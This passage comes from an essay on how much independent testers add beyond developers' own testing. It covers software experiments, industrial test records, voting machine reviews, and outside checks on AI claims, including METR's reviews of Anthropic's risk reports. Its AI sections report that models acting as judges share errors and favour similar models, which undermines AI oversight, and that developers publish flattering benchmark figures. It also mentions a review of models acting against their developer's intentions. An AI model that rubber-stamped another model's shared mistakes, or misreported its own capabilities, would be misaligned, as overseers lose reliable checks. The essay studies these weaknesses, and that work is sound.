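The tools located errors of this kind better than testing did. The seeded bugs came from the project's own records, so the developers had already found them once, probably by ordinary means, which should have favoured the testers. The experimenters still warn that their results do not generalise, because the experiment was so complicated to set up.

Brat and colleagues also describe an earlier contest in which two teams built a badge reader from the same requirements, which contained two deliberate errors. The team that wrote a formal, mathematical specification found both, and the team that used a conventional process found neither. This contest also had only one project per condition, but it is relevant to cases where the developer and the outside tester work from the same wrong specification. Restating requirements in another language seems to be one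 way to notice errors in them. However, the formal team left both errors uncorrected, and its program passed 77 of 100 tests. With the corrections, it would have passed about 98.

### When testers agree on almost nothing

In all the experiments described so far, someone could say whether a reported defect was real. That isn't true of usability testing or of testing AI models. Rolf Molich and colleagues have run a series of Comparative Usability Evaluations, in which separate professional teams examine the same product and report the problems its users would have.

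In *Comparative Usability Evaluation* (Molich, Ede and colleagues, 2004), nine organisations evaluated the e-mail site Hotmail and reported 310 different problems. Three quarters of these, 232, appeared in only one organisation's report, and only two appeared in six or more. Different choices of what to test explain part of this, but even on tasks that most teams had used, about 70% of the findings were unique to one team. *Comparative Usability Evaluation 4* (Molich and Dumas, 2008) found a similar result when 17 teams evaluated a hotel's booking site. Of the 340 issues reported, 205 were unique to one team, and the teams classed 61 of those as serious or critical.

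Nearly every team found many problems that the others missed, but low overlap is expected when a product has very many problems and each team finds few of them, even if the teams have the same methods and skills. Suppose that Hotmail had about 680 problems and that each of nine identical teams had a 6.5% chance of noticing any given one. Together they would find about 310, and about 75% of those would be found by only one team. A tenth identical team would report 44 problems, 24 of them new. With a larger budget, the first team might have found as many additional problems as the other teams did.

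Many unique findings may be one evaluator's opinion. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What You Get Is What You See*, tested this by giving experienced professionals identical video recordings of five people using a website. Nine of them watched the same moderated sessions, and each reported on average a third of the problems that the nine reported between them. Each reported on average half of the problems that at least one of the nine considered critical or serious. When several reported the same problem, about a quarter of the time one rated it critical and another rated it minor.

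Judgement therefore accounts for a good deal of the disagreement, since nothing else differed. The unique findings may still be real, because evaluators differ in attention as well as opinion, and only one of nine may notice a real difficulty. But a count of unique findings doesn't separate real difficulties from one evaluator's idiosyncratic opinions. Someone has to check the findings against something other than another evaluator's report, for instance by watching whether new users run into the same trouble. Until then, it seems wrong to me to count all 232 unique Hotmail findings as additional problems found.

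### Language models that check each other

Language models have made it cheap to produce a second program or a second set of tests. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) attributes the recent return of interest in N-version programming to this. It is also easier with models than with people to separate the effect of a new tester from the effect of a new method, because an experimenter can change the model and keep the instructions the same.

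*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and on a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and models picked among them at random, the figure would be 33%. When one model checks another's work, sharing a wrong answer is worse than giving different wrong answers, because a disagreement at least reveals a problem, whereas a checker that makes the same mistake will approve it.

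Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. Buying the checker from a different supplier could avoid that kind of dependence. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and architectures differed. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure that allows for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

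Some of this may be an artefact of wrong official answers. Good models make few errors, and an unusually large share of those may be on questions where the official answer is wrong. Two models that both answer such a question correctly then count as making the same mistake. I doubt this explains all of it, and the screening of job applicants is evidence from a different kind of task. The models in both studies are also much weaker than those of late 2026, and the trend may not have continued. The coding agents that Ron and colleagues tested in 2026 still failed together nearly four times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The ratio for Knight and Leveson's students was about ten, but the two groups of programs had been screened differently, so the ratios don't fairly compare people with models.

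*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct their own errors as readily as a user's. It placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier output, so that only the apparent author changed. Models often corrected the user's error but not their own, and the rate of this blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models evidently could find these errors but often didn't. Models trained on the outcomes of their own attempts, as most current models are, seemed less prone to it.

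In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 11 models to write tests for programs, some correct and some not. The tests were 57% more accurate and detected 24% more bugs when the program in the prompt was correct. A model shown faulty code tends to take its expected results from that code, and a test written that way will pass because of the defect. The experiment did not depend on who had written the code, so a different model shown the same faulty code is exposed to the same error.

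An easy remedy for these two effects is to give the tester the specification but not the code or the conversation that produced it. A fresh copy of the same model can test this way, but it will still have any misconceptions the model had when it wrote the program. If Kim and colleagues are right, a strong model from a rival company will share many of them.

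## Industrial records: repeated tests and defects found late

Company records are better evidence than experiments of how much late testing repeats earlier testing in practice, because they cover second testers who inherit old test scripts and work to a deadline with only a rough idea of what other people have already checked. They are worse evidence of why one tester finds more than another, since experiments control what the second tester knows and does.

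### One function on a phone

Engström and Runeson (2013), in *Test Overlay in an Emerging Software Product Line*, followed the manual testing of one function on a company's Android devices for 22 weeks. The 17-person team that developed the feature also ran the feature tests. Ten dedicated testers ran integration tests, and teams in a separate product organisation ran system tests. The study covered all the feature tests, most of the integration tests and a small part of the system tests. The three groups ran 192 test cases a total of 517 times, far more often than the test managers had expected, and 15 of the runs failed.

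How many of these tests count as repeats depends on how finely they are described. Engström and Runeson classified each test case by how it used the function and what it was for, first broadly and then in more detail. For instance, 59 test cases checked that the function worked over Bluetooth with 59 different device models. Under the broad description these are all the same test, so 58 are repeats, but under the most detailed description, which includes the device model, none are.

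| How the test cases are described | Test cases with that much detail | Different things tested | Repeats | Repeats between test levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad use, broad purpose | 192 | 19 | 173 (90%) | 14 |
| Specific scenario, broad purpose | 27 | 20 | 7 (26%) | 5 |
| Broad use, specific brand or interacting function | 135 | 54 | 81 (60%) | 2 |
| Broad use, specific model | 112 | 112 | 0 | 0 |

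On the broad count, 90% of the test cases covered nothing new. But only 14 of the 173 repeats, or 8%, came from two levels testing the same thing. Most of the rest were repeats within system testing, where 141 test cases covered 15 different things.

The second row seems to contradict this, since five of its seven repeats were between levels, but seven is too few to support a conclusion. The zero in the last row is also weak evidence, because only the system testers wrote tests in that much detail. The third row is better evidence. It includes 15 integration tests and 117 system tests, with no overlap between the two groups.

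Neither the broad count nor the detailed one is simply correct. Testing a 59th phone is a waste of time if the function treats all phones alike, but nobody knew for certain that it did. The failures suggest that varying the equipment may be worthwhile, because 13 of the 15 failed runs were system tests with a specific model of device or memory, the tests that look most repetitive on the broad count. However, 11 runs failed in the same week, and the failures were concentrated in one session and four variants of memory, so they may have had only one or two causes.

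The testers also ran the same test cases repeatedly. Even on the most detailed count, 35% of runs repeated an earlier one. New versions of the software arrived about twice a week, and a rerun can show that a change broke something that used to work. Engström and Runeson had no record of what changed between versions, so 35% is an upper limit on the wasted runs at that level of detail.

### Why the figure for Scania is so much lower

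At Scania, Bisht and colleagues found that 12 of 280 scripted tests (4.29%) were redundant. They looked only for repeats between test levels, which explains most of the difference from the 90% in the phone study. That study's 14 repeats between levels amount to 7% of its 192 test cases.

The Scania figure also looks small because it is a share of all 280 tests. Of these, 213 tested individual control units, the small computers that run a truck's functions, and only 67 tested the complete vehicle. If all twelve redundant tests were among the 67, then 18% of the later, complete-vehicle tests repeated earlier work, which is a more useful figure for deciding what the later testers should do.

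The definition was also stricter, and judging which inputs the software should treat alike takes inside knowledge. The researchers first found 11 redundant tests. Two Scania test engineers reviewed the list, rejected two of the tests and added three others. The researchers had counted the inputs in those three as different because other control units were in different states, but the engineers knew that the unit under test would treat those states as equivalent.

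Bisht and colleagues found many more gaps than repeats. The scripted tests did not fully verify 58 of the 444 requirements (13.06%). For 24 of these, testers could not put the control unit into the right state or observe it well enough. The other 34 had no matching scripted test, though testers may have covered some of them in exploratory testing, where they make up the tests as they go. The study did not include records of exploratory testing, so the true number of gaps may be closer to 24 than to 58.

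A redundant test wastes some hours in an expensive truck, but a gap in testing can let a defect reach the driver. Removing all twelve redundant tests would not have closed any gaps unless someone had used the time saved to write new tests.

### Copied steps and repeated tests

Researchers can also look for repetition by comparing the text of the tests. In *Exploring Test Overlap in System Integration*, Flemström, Afzal and Sundmark (2016) did this for manual system integration tests from four projects at a large Swedish vehicle manufacturer. They found many shared sequences of steps but very few tests that overlapped completely. Some of the shared steps were worth automating, but they found no tests that the company could easily remove.

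The same pattern appears in insurance software. *Can Clone Detection Support Test Comprehension?*, by Hauptmann, Junker and colleagues, examined 4,121 manual system tests for seven systems at the reinsurer Munich Re. It counted a passage as copied if at least 30 consecutive words appeared more than once, allowing for small differences. The share of copied text ranged from 43.3% to 85.9% across the test suites.

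Tests that share copied passages are not necessarily redundant, because tests of different things can need the same steps. A tester who wants to check a payment calculation has to log in, create a customer and open the right screen, and so does a tester who wants to check something else about that customer. Hauptmann and colleagues found that the copied passages contained more instructions and checks, and fewer input values, than the tests generally. Testers had often copied a procedure and changed the data, so whether the new test is a repeat depends on the data. If the original test used a payment of 100 euros, changing it to 101 will probably test the same thing, but changing it to minus 100 probably will not.

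To estimate how much the company could save, Hauptmann and colleagues looked for tests that begin with the same steps and might be merged. Merging them would shorten the test suites by 11% to 25% in three systems and by less than 3% in the other four. The suite with 85.9% copied text would shrink by only about 13%. They warn that the company may have good reasons to keep such tests separate, for instance if testers run them at different times.

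Copied text also matters when an outsider takes over a developer's scripts. If the scripts always create the test data in the same way, the outsider will start from that data too, even after changing the last few steps. Neither party will then see what happens when a customer's record is incomplete or out of date.

### Why testers repeat work

Some repetition is deliberate. Flemström, Sundmark and Afzal's *Vertical Test Reuse for Embedded Systems* reviews research on using the same tests at several levels of integration, which other researchers had proposed to save effort and make testing more effective. Repeating a test makes sense when the surroundings change, because a warning light that responds correctly to a simulated radar may respond too late to a real one. Bisht and colleagues list the need to verify a function again in a new context among the causes of redundancy at Scania.

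Other repetition comes from setting up a test. A test of emergency braking in a complete truck has to activate the speed check, even when its purpose is to see what happens afterwards. The test is redundant only if all it does is activate functions that someone has already tested in the same way. Test documents at Scania did not always show which steps were preparation.

Most of the remaining causes involve people not knowing what others have tested. Teams at Scania worked largely in isolation, with different tools and kinds of document. At the phone company, system testers worked from customers' requirements, many of which were the same, so they repeatedly tested the same general functions. Integration testers kept rerunning a fixed set of tests. Several teams managed the integration suite, which contained repeated tests even when Engström and Runeson accounted for differences in brand and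 interacting function. One person was mainly responsible for the feature suite, which contained no repeats at that level of detail.

Employees also misjudged where the repetition was. Eight of the nine whom Engström and Runeson interviewed felt that there was a lot of it, but they expected it between feature and integration testing and believed that good communication had solved the problem in system testing. Feature and integration tests shared less than 15% of what they covered at every level of detail. When coverage was described broadly, system tests shared 44% with integration tests and 29% with feature tests.

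The system testers belonged to a different organisation from the other two groups. Being in different organisations may have caused overlap, but being on different continents did not seem to. This is a reason to expect an outside tester to cover many of the same broad topics as the developer, though the specific tests may still differ, as they did here. The study covered one function, chosen for its complexity, at one company, so the percentages are unlikely to apply elsewhere.

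### Adding missing tests at a finance company

Counting repeated tests does not show whether fixing the test plan leaves users with fewer defects. *Effect of Test Completeness and Redundancy Measurement on Post Release Failures*, by Gergely, Beszédes and colleagues, reports data on both the repeated tests and the defects found after release. The researchers worked with a finance company that had hired an outside software firm to change a large administrative system. Representatives of the developer and the customer first tested the changes together. The customer's staff then ran an acceptance test at their workplace, and the researchers measured this second stage.

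In the first acceptance test, 55 users carried out 1,578 test runs over three weeks. A modified version of the system recorded which procedures, or blocks of code, each run used. By the end, the users had run only 36% of the procedures the developer had changed. Coverage grew quickly for a few days and then hardly at all, so most later runs went through code that someone had already tested.

The researchers used three methods to select smaller sets of runs that would have covered about the same code. Depending on the method, the smaller set contained as little as 8% of the runs or as much as about 59% of the recorded activity. They concluded that at least 40% of the testing was redundant. This may overstate the wasted effort, because two runs can use the same procedure with different data and only one of them may reveal a defect.

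Four months later, the company tested another large set of changes. This time the researchers monitored coverage during the test. When coverage levelled off after about two weeks, system architects and test experts wrote new tests for the procedures that nobody had used, and coverage rose to 95%. In the five weeks after release, users reported 214 defects, compared with 477 after the first release.

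Gergely and colleagues don't claim to have proved that better coverage caused the improvement. The second release contained different changes, its acceptance test lasted a week longer and involved five more users, and the company had reorganised its planning. The rise in coverage is also partly a change in measurement, because the first list of changed procedures included code that the business no longer used, which the developers removed from the second list. But the steep rise just after the new tests were added was real, because the list had already been cleaned up by then.

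Defect reports in the first test peaked in the second week and then dropped sharply because the users had mostly stopped reaching new code. In the second test, reports stayed fairly high until the end. A manager could have mistaken the drop in the first test for a sign that the software was nearly ready, but a drop is reassuring only if testers are still trying new things.

The company also got this result without trying to remove redundant tests. It had decided that coverage mattered more, and the users carried out more runs in the second test than in the first. If the new tests caused even part of the improvement, filling gaps helped this company more than removing repeats would have.

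### What later testers find

*Faults-slip-through* (Damm, Lundberg and Wohlin, 2006) proposed a way to measure how many faults should have been found sooner. A company decides which kinds of fault each stage of testing should find. When testers find a fault, they record the stage at which they found it and the earlier stage, if any, at which finding it would have been more cost-effective. A fault has slipped through if it has an earlier stage recorded. In one published table of this kind, function testers had found 56 faults that unit testing should have found.

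Suppose an independent team finds 30 defects that the developer's suite missed. Unit tests should have caught 18 of them and integration tests 7, while the other 5 appear only in the complete system. All 30 count as added finds, but if a repair takes two hours during unit testing and ten during system testing, leaving the 18 unit-level defects for the independent team adds 144 hours of repair work. The developer could avoid much of that by improving its own unit tests. The company may still need the independent team for the other defects, but a large number of added finds can mean that the team is catching defects the developer should have caught earlier, when repairs take less time.

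The measure depends on the company's opinion of which stage of testing should have caught each fault, and practitioners disagree about that. Pretschner and Gregor report that some organisations find that their unit and integration tests check the same thing, and some find problems during integration that unit tests could have caught. Others conclude that unit tests cannot find the problems that matter to them.

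Later tests can also miss defects that earlier ones would catch easily. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) examines cases in which faulty code produces a wrong intermediate result but the output is still correct. For instance, if a truck's software misreads its speed as 81 instead of 80, a later step that only checks whether the truck is moving will give the right answer. Among the study's 386 real bugs from six Java projects, errors almost never disappeared this way in tests of small units of code, but they did so substantially more often in tests of the whole system. A system tester can therefore run the defective code, see the correct output and pass it. Checking intermediate results would help, but an outsider often can't see them.

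Developers who build software on another group's component are a different kind of late tester. Long, Yoon and colleagues (2012), in *Overlap and Synergy in Testing Software Components Across Loosely-Coupled Communities*, studied two widely used open-source components and nine programs that depended on them. The programs' developers wrote tests for their own purposes, but those tests also exercised the component underneath, sometimes calling its functions with a wider range of values than the component's own tests did. The developers also often built the component on systems that its provider had not explicitly tested. Developers of the version control program Subversion, for instance, had to get one of the components working on every operating system they supported.

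Long and colleagues also found that the dependent programs' tests could often reveal faults in the component, even when a program used it only through another program. The provider's tests might reveal the same faults, so this alone doesn't show that the dependent programs' tests added anything. The wider range of values and systems is better evidence that they did. These users needed the component to do things its provider had not thought to try, even though they were not trying to be independent testers.

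Records of who found which defects also change after release. *Measuring Test Effectiveness* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) describes a measure suggested by the testing specialist Dorothy Graham that is much like IEEE's effectiveness. If integration testing finds 56 of the 70 faults known at release, it is 80% effective. If users then find another 70 in six months, the total becomes 140 and the figure falls to 40%, and it can fall again a year later.

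Defects that nobody notices never enter the record, however long it is kept. The record also cannot show how many of the defects the developer had already repaired would have been found by an independent team too. That number would matter on the next project if the developer's testing got worse.

### When a separate team is worth its cost

IV&V succeeded on NASA's Space Shuttle but brought no benefit on the two flight dynamics projects mentioned earlier. One likely reason is that a missed defect could do more harm on the Shuttle. An error in its flight software could have killed the crew, while the analysts who used flight dynamics software on the ground to calculate a satellite's orbit and orientation had some chance of noticing a strange result.

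Suppose an IV&V team costs $200,000 and catches 20 defects that would otherwise have reached users. If each would have cost $3,000 to repair later, the team saves only $60,000. But if one of those defects also had a 1% chance of destroying a $500 million spacecraft, catching it alone is worth $5 million on average. The team finds 20 defects in both cases, so IV&V can fail to pay for itself even when it catches defects the developer missed. On a small project, the cost of teaching a new team how the system works is also spread over fewer defects.

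The US military separates two kinds of testing more formally. In *developmental testing*, a procurement programme's managers and contractors check whether equipment meets its specification. In *operational testing*, a separate agency in each armed service has ordinary troops use the equipment under realistic conditions. Congress created an office in 1983 to oversee operational testing of major programmes and report on the results. In 2008, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported a sharp increase in the number of systems that failed operational testing because they were not reliable or maintainable enough.

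Operational testers work for a different organisation from the developers, but they also use different methods. A radio may work perfectly for an engineer on a test bench and then fail after two weeks in a dusty vehicle with a tired operator. An independent laboratory that repeated the bench tests would probably have passed it too. Operational testers seem to find such failures more because they test differently than because they work for someone else.

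A failed operational test does not prove that earlier tests missed something. A programme may enter operational testing with problems it already knows about, because postponing the test would be expensive or embarrassing. The finance company similarly based its release dates mostly on business deadlines and accepted some outstanding defects. The failure rate alone does not separate known defects from new ones, so counting what operational testing added would require comparing the testers' report with the programme's own list of known problems.

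### Voting machines that passed laboratory tests

American voting machines are a clearer case of two outside testers getting different results. In the 2000s, manufacturers sent their machines to accredited private laboratories, which tested them against federal standards. In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned researchers led by the University of California to review systems that had passed these tests and were in use in the state. They found serious security flaws in all three of the main systems they examined, made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. An attacker with access to the equipment could have interfered with how it recorded or counted votes.

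The laboratories had mainly checked whether the machines met the standards. They tested whether the machines counted accurately and withstood heat and vibration, and whether the code followed coding conventions. The California researchers investigated what an attacker could make the machines do. One group read the source code for weaknesses, and another tried to break into the machines. A laboratory could have carefully done every test the standards required and still missed what these researchers found, because the standards required little testing against attacks.

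The manufacturers chose and paid the laboratories, so the laboratories lacked the financial independence that IEEE 1012 describes. A laboratory that failed too many machines might have lost customers, which may have made the laboratories less thorough. But a laboratory with public funding and the same list of tests would still have had no particular reason to look for a way to break in. The California review changed the funding, the people and the method together, so it can't show how much each one mattered.

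Other researchers had already published some of the weaknesses in Diebold's machines before 2007. These still count as added finds compared with the laboratory tests, but they also show that finding a defect is not enough to get it repaired. Malfunctions on election day would not have been a reliable guide to the flaws, since a security flaw may cause no trouble until somebody exploits it, and a successful attacker would try to leave no trace.

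Manufacturers and some election officials objected that the review was unrealistic. The researchers had the source code and plenty of access to the machines, without the locks, seals and poll workers that an attacker would face in an election. This is a good reason not to treat the review as an estimate of how likely an attack was, but it is a weaker objection to the flaws themselves, which existed regardless of who guarded the machines. The researchers also had only a few weeks to find them. Bowen withdrew the state's approval of the three systems, then approved them again with new restrictions and security procedures. The state had never imposed these in response to the laboratories' passing results.

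## AI claims assessed by both the developer and outsiders

The voting machine laboratories and the California researchers asked different questions, so comparing their results doesn't show whether either answered its own correctly. AI developers often publish a figure for what their system can do, and an outsider can measure the same thing. Medicine has the longest record of such comparisons.

### A sepsis alarm and 86 radiology algorithms

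Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, whose electronic records system many American hospitals use, supplies a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. The usual measure of accuracy for such a model is the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model.

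*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level examined, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. That is a fair objection to the alarm figures, but changing the alert level can't change the AUC, which covers all possible levels.

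Much of the difference came from timing. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they also counted scores from the first three hours afterwards, the AUC for the same patients rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then, doctors may have ordered tests or antibiotics, so the record the model uses can already reflect their suspicions. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy fell to roughly chance once they removed every score from after clinicians had begun to respond. The 0.80 may be a correct measurement, but a hospital buys the model to warn doctors about patients they don't yet suspect of having sepsis, and 0.63 is a better guide to how well it does that.

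*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared the internal and external performance of 86 algorithms that read medical images. Performance was lower on the external images for 70 of them (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%), including 21 (24%) for which it fell by at least 0.10. If the differences were due only to chance, about half of the algorithms should have done better on the external images.

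In that review, "external" describes where the images came from, not who ran the test, so the review is better evidence about the effect of new data than of new testers. An algorithm can learn patterns specific to one hospital, such as its scanner settings or mix of patients, that don't apply at the next, even if the developers did nothing wrong. The review also supports many of the original results, since 44 of the 86 algorithms lost less than 0.05 or lost nothing.

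### Benchmark scores that changed

Developers of frontier AI models publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. In December 2024, OpenAI said its model o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better tools around the model, let it compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI's figure came from an earlier set of 180 problems, and Epoch used a later one of 290. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since random variation would typically move scores on sets of this size by only two or three percentage points. If the later set includes the earlier one, the choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. A quarter of the 180 problems is 45, and solving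 those alone would give a score of about 15% on the set of 290.

The model had also changed. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning benchmarks, had measured the December version at 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and at 87.5% with far more computing. The released version scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one. ARC Prize ran all of these tests itself, so a change of tester can't explain the drop.

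TechCrunch (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied* that OpenAI had also published a lower figure for o3, which matched Epoch's, so OpenAI's December claim was not simply false. Epoch confirmed one of OpenAI's numbers and showed that the better-known one was a poor guide to the product people could use.

A developer can also give the outside tester a version that it doesn't release, so even genuine results may not apply to the released model. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, adapted for conversation, reached second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. When LMArena added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd.

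The clearest evidence on how test settings affect scores comes from ARC Prize's September 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. The model plays through a *harness*, a program that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines how much of the earlier play it can still see. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own methods of managing the record of earlier play.

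OpenAI said that Astra saturates the benchmark, which the 99.9% supports. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The higher score may reasonably matter more to someone who will run Astra with OpenAI's tools. But someone choosing between Astra and a rival shouldn't compare 99.9% with the rival's score on the standard harness, because the rival might also improve with tools designed for it.

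### Sorting the causes

These cases involve four causes of difference, and chance is always a fifth. The table lists suggested ways to check whether each one explains a particular difference.

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Radiology algorithms reading another hospital's images | Run one procedure on both sets of data |
| Model version | o3 in December 2024 and in April 2025 | Test a version that both parties can identify and still run |
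| Settings and tools | Astra with two harnesses | Rerun the test with the other party's harness and computing budget |
| Scoring | Sepsis scores from before or after onset | Have both parties score the same outputs |
| Chance | Two runs of a short test | Repeat the test and see how much the results vary |

Chance affects test scores more than many published comparisons suggest. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 50 problems. Two runs of the test will differ by up to 20 percentage points about 95% of the time. With 300 problems, that range falls to about 8 points. If the developer runs the 50-problem test five times and publishes the best result, it will report about 58% on average, although the model's true rate is 50%. An outsider who runs the test once will probably get a lower score, even with the same model, problems and settings.

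None of the causes in the table requires a different organisation. ARC Prize produced both of Astra's scores, and the Michigan researchers produced both 0.63 and 0.80. Independence matters because somebody has to choose the settings, and the developer has an interest in choosing flattering ones. In all of these cases, the more prominent number was the higher one. The cases are not a random sample, though, because an outside test that reproduces the developer's figure seldom makes the news.

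### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence for it

Some of the most important claims developers make are judgments about risk rather than scores, such as that a model's risk is low or that it hasn't reached a threshold at which the company has promised stronger precautions. An outsider can check such a claim only if it is specific enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. Every company scored below 25% on how well it defined the risk it would tolerate. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had the highest overall score, 34%.

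METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about AI. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would lead to catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but did not think the report supported it. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

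METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's report to go on. METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for Anthropic's planned revisions, but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

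### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

The next disagreement was about a threshold that is more concrete than most. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where Anthropic's AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. Anthropic updated this threshold in its August *Risk Report* (2026), so that report's conclusion is not directly comparable with February's.

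Anthropic published the August report, covering the period to 15 July, on the 14th, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

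In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk is high.

METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because a speed-up of 1.2 is also less than two, and a reader of the public report couldn't have known that the estimate was so close to the threshold. Anthropic had some reason for its wording, since it thought its estimate was probably too high. But the estimate was too uncertain and too close to two to establish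 which side the true value was on.

### Estimates with different dates and definitions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The table compares these figures.

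| Who made the estimate | What period or models it covers | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report | Models to 15 July | How much faster AI makes research | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic, private report | Models to 15 July | The same | Just below 2, plausibly more |
| METR, review | Models to 15 July | One of Anthropic's leading indicators | 1.97 |
| Anthropic, system card | September | Speed-up, as thezvi reports it | At least 1.5 |
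| METR, assessment | October | Rate of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2, perhaps 1.3 or 3 |

The system card and METR's assessment are consistent, since a speed-up of two is also a speed-up of at least 1.5. The table's rows measure different things, so they shouldn't be read as a trend. METR's estimate for October covers acceleration from every cause, including new staff and better ideas, while Anthropic's public claim was only about the part due to AI.

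Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold could depend on whether the threshold counts all of the acceleration or only AI's contribution. METR's best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress used to run at 1 unit a year and now runs at 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit and would have raised the pace to only 1.8 by itself, short of the 2 needed to cross the threshold. This simple addition ignores the way causes can reinforce one another. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

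METR's main quantitative evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

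The choice of models also mattered. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. According to thezvi, recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that there were three of these models and that their training runs finished between July and October. Some of the evidence for October therefore didn't exist when Anthropic wrote its August report.

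METR analysed scores that Anthropic had supplied and did not run the unreleased models, so only its analysis was independent. If Anthropic's internal tests overstate what the new models can do, METR's result will probably have the same error. Epoch ran o3 itself, so its test did not have this weakness.

In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, the company's research may not speed up by the same amount. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait weeks for a training run, and the company may learn nothing from many of the extra experiments.

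### What access adds and what redactions hide

METR also published a much smaller review on 20 October, in the weeks before the November documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August report's argument about models that act against their developer's intentions. They called the review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication.

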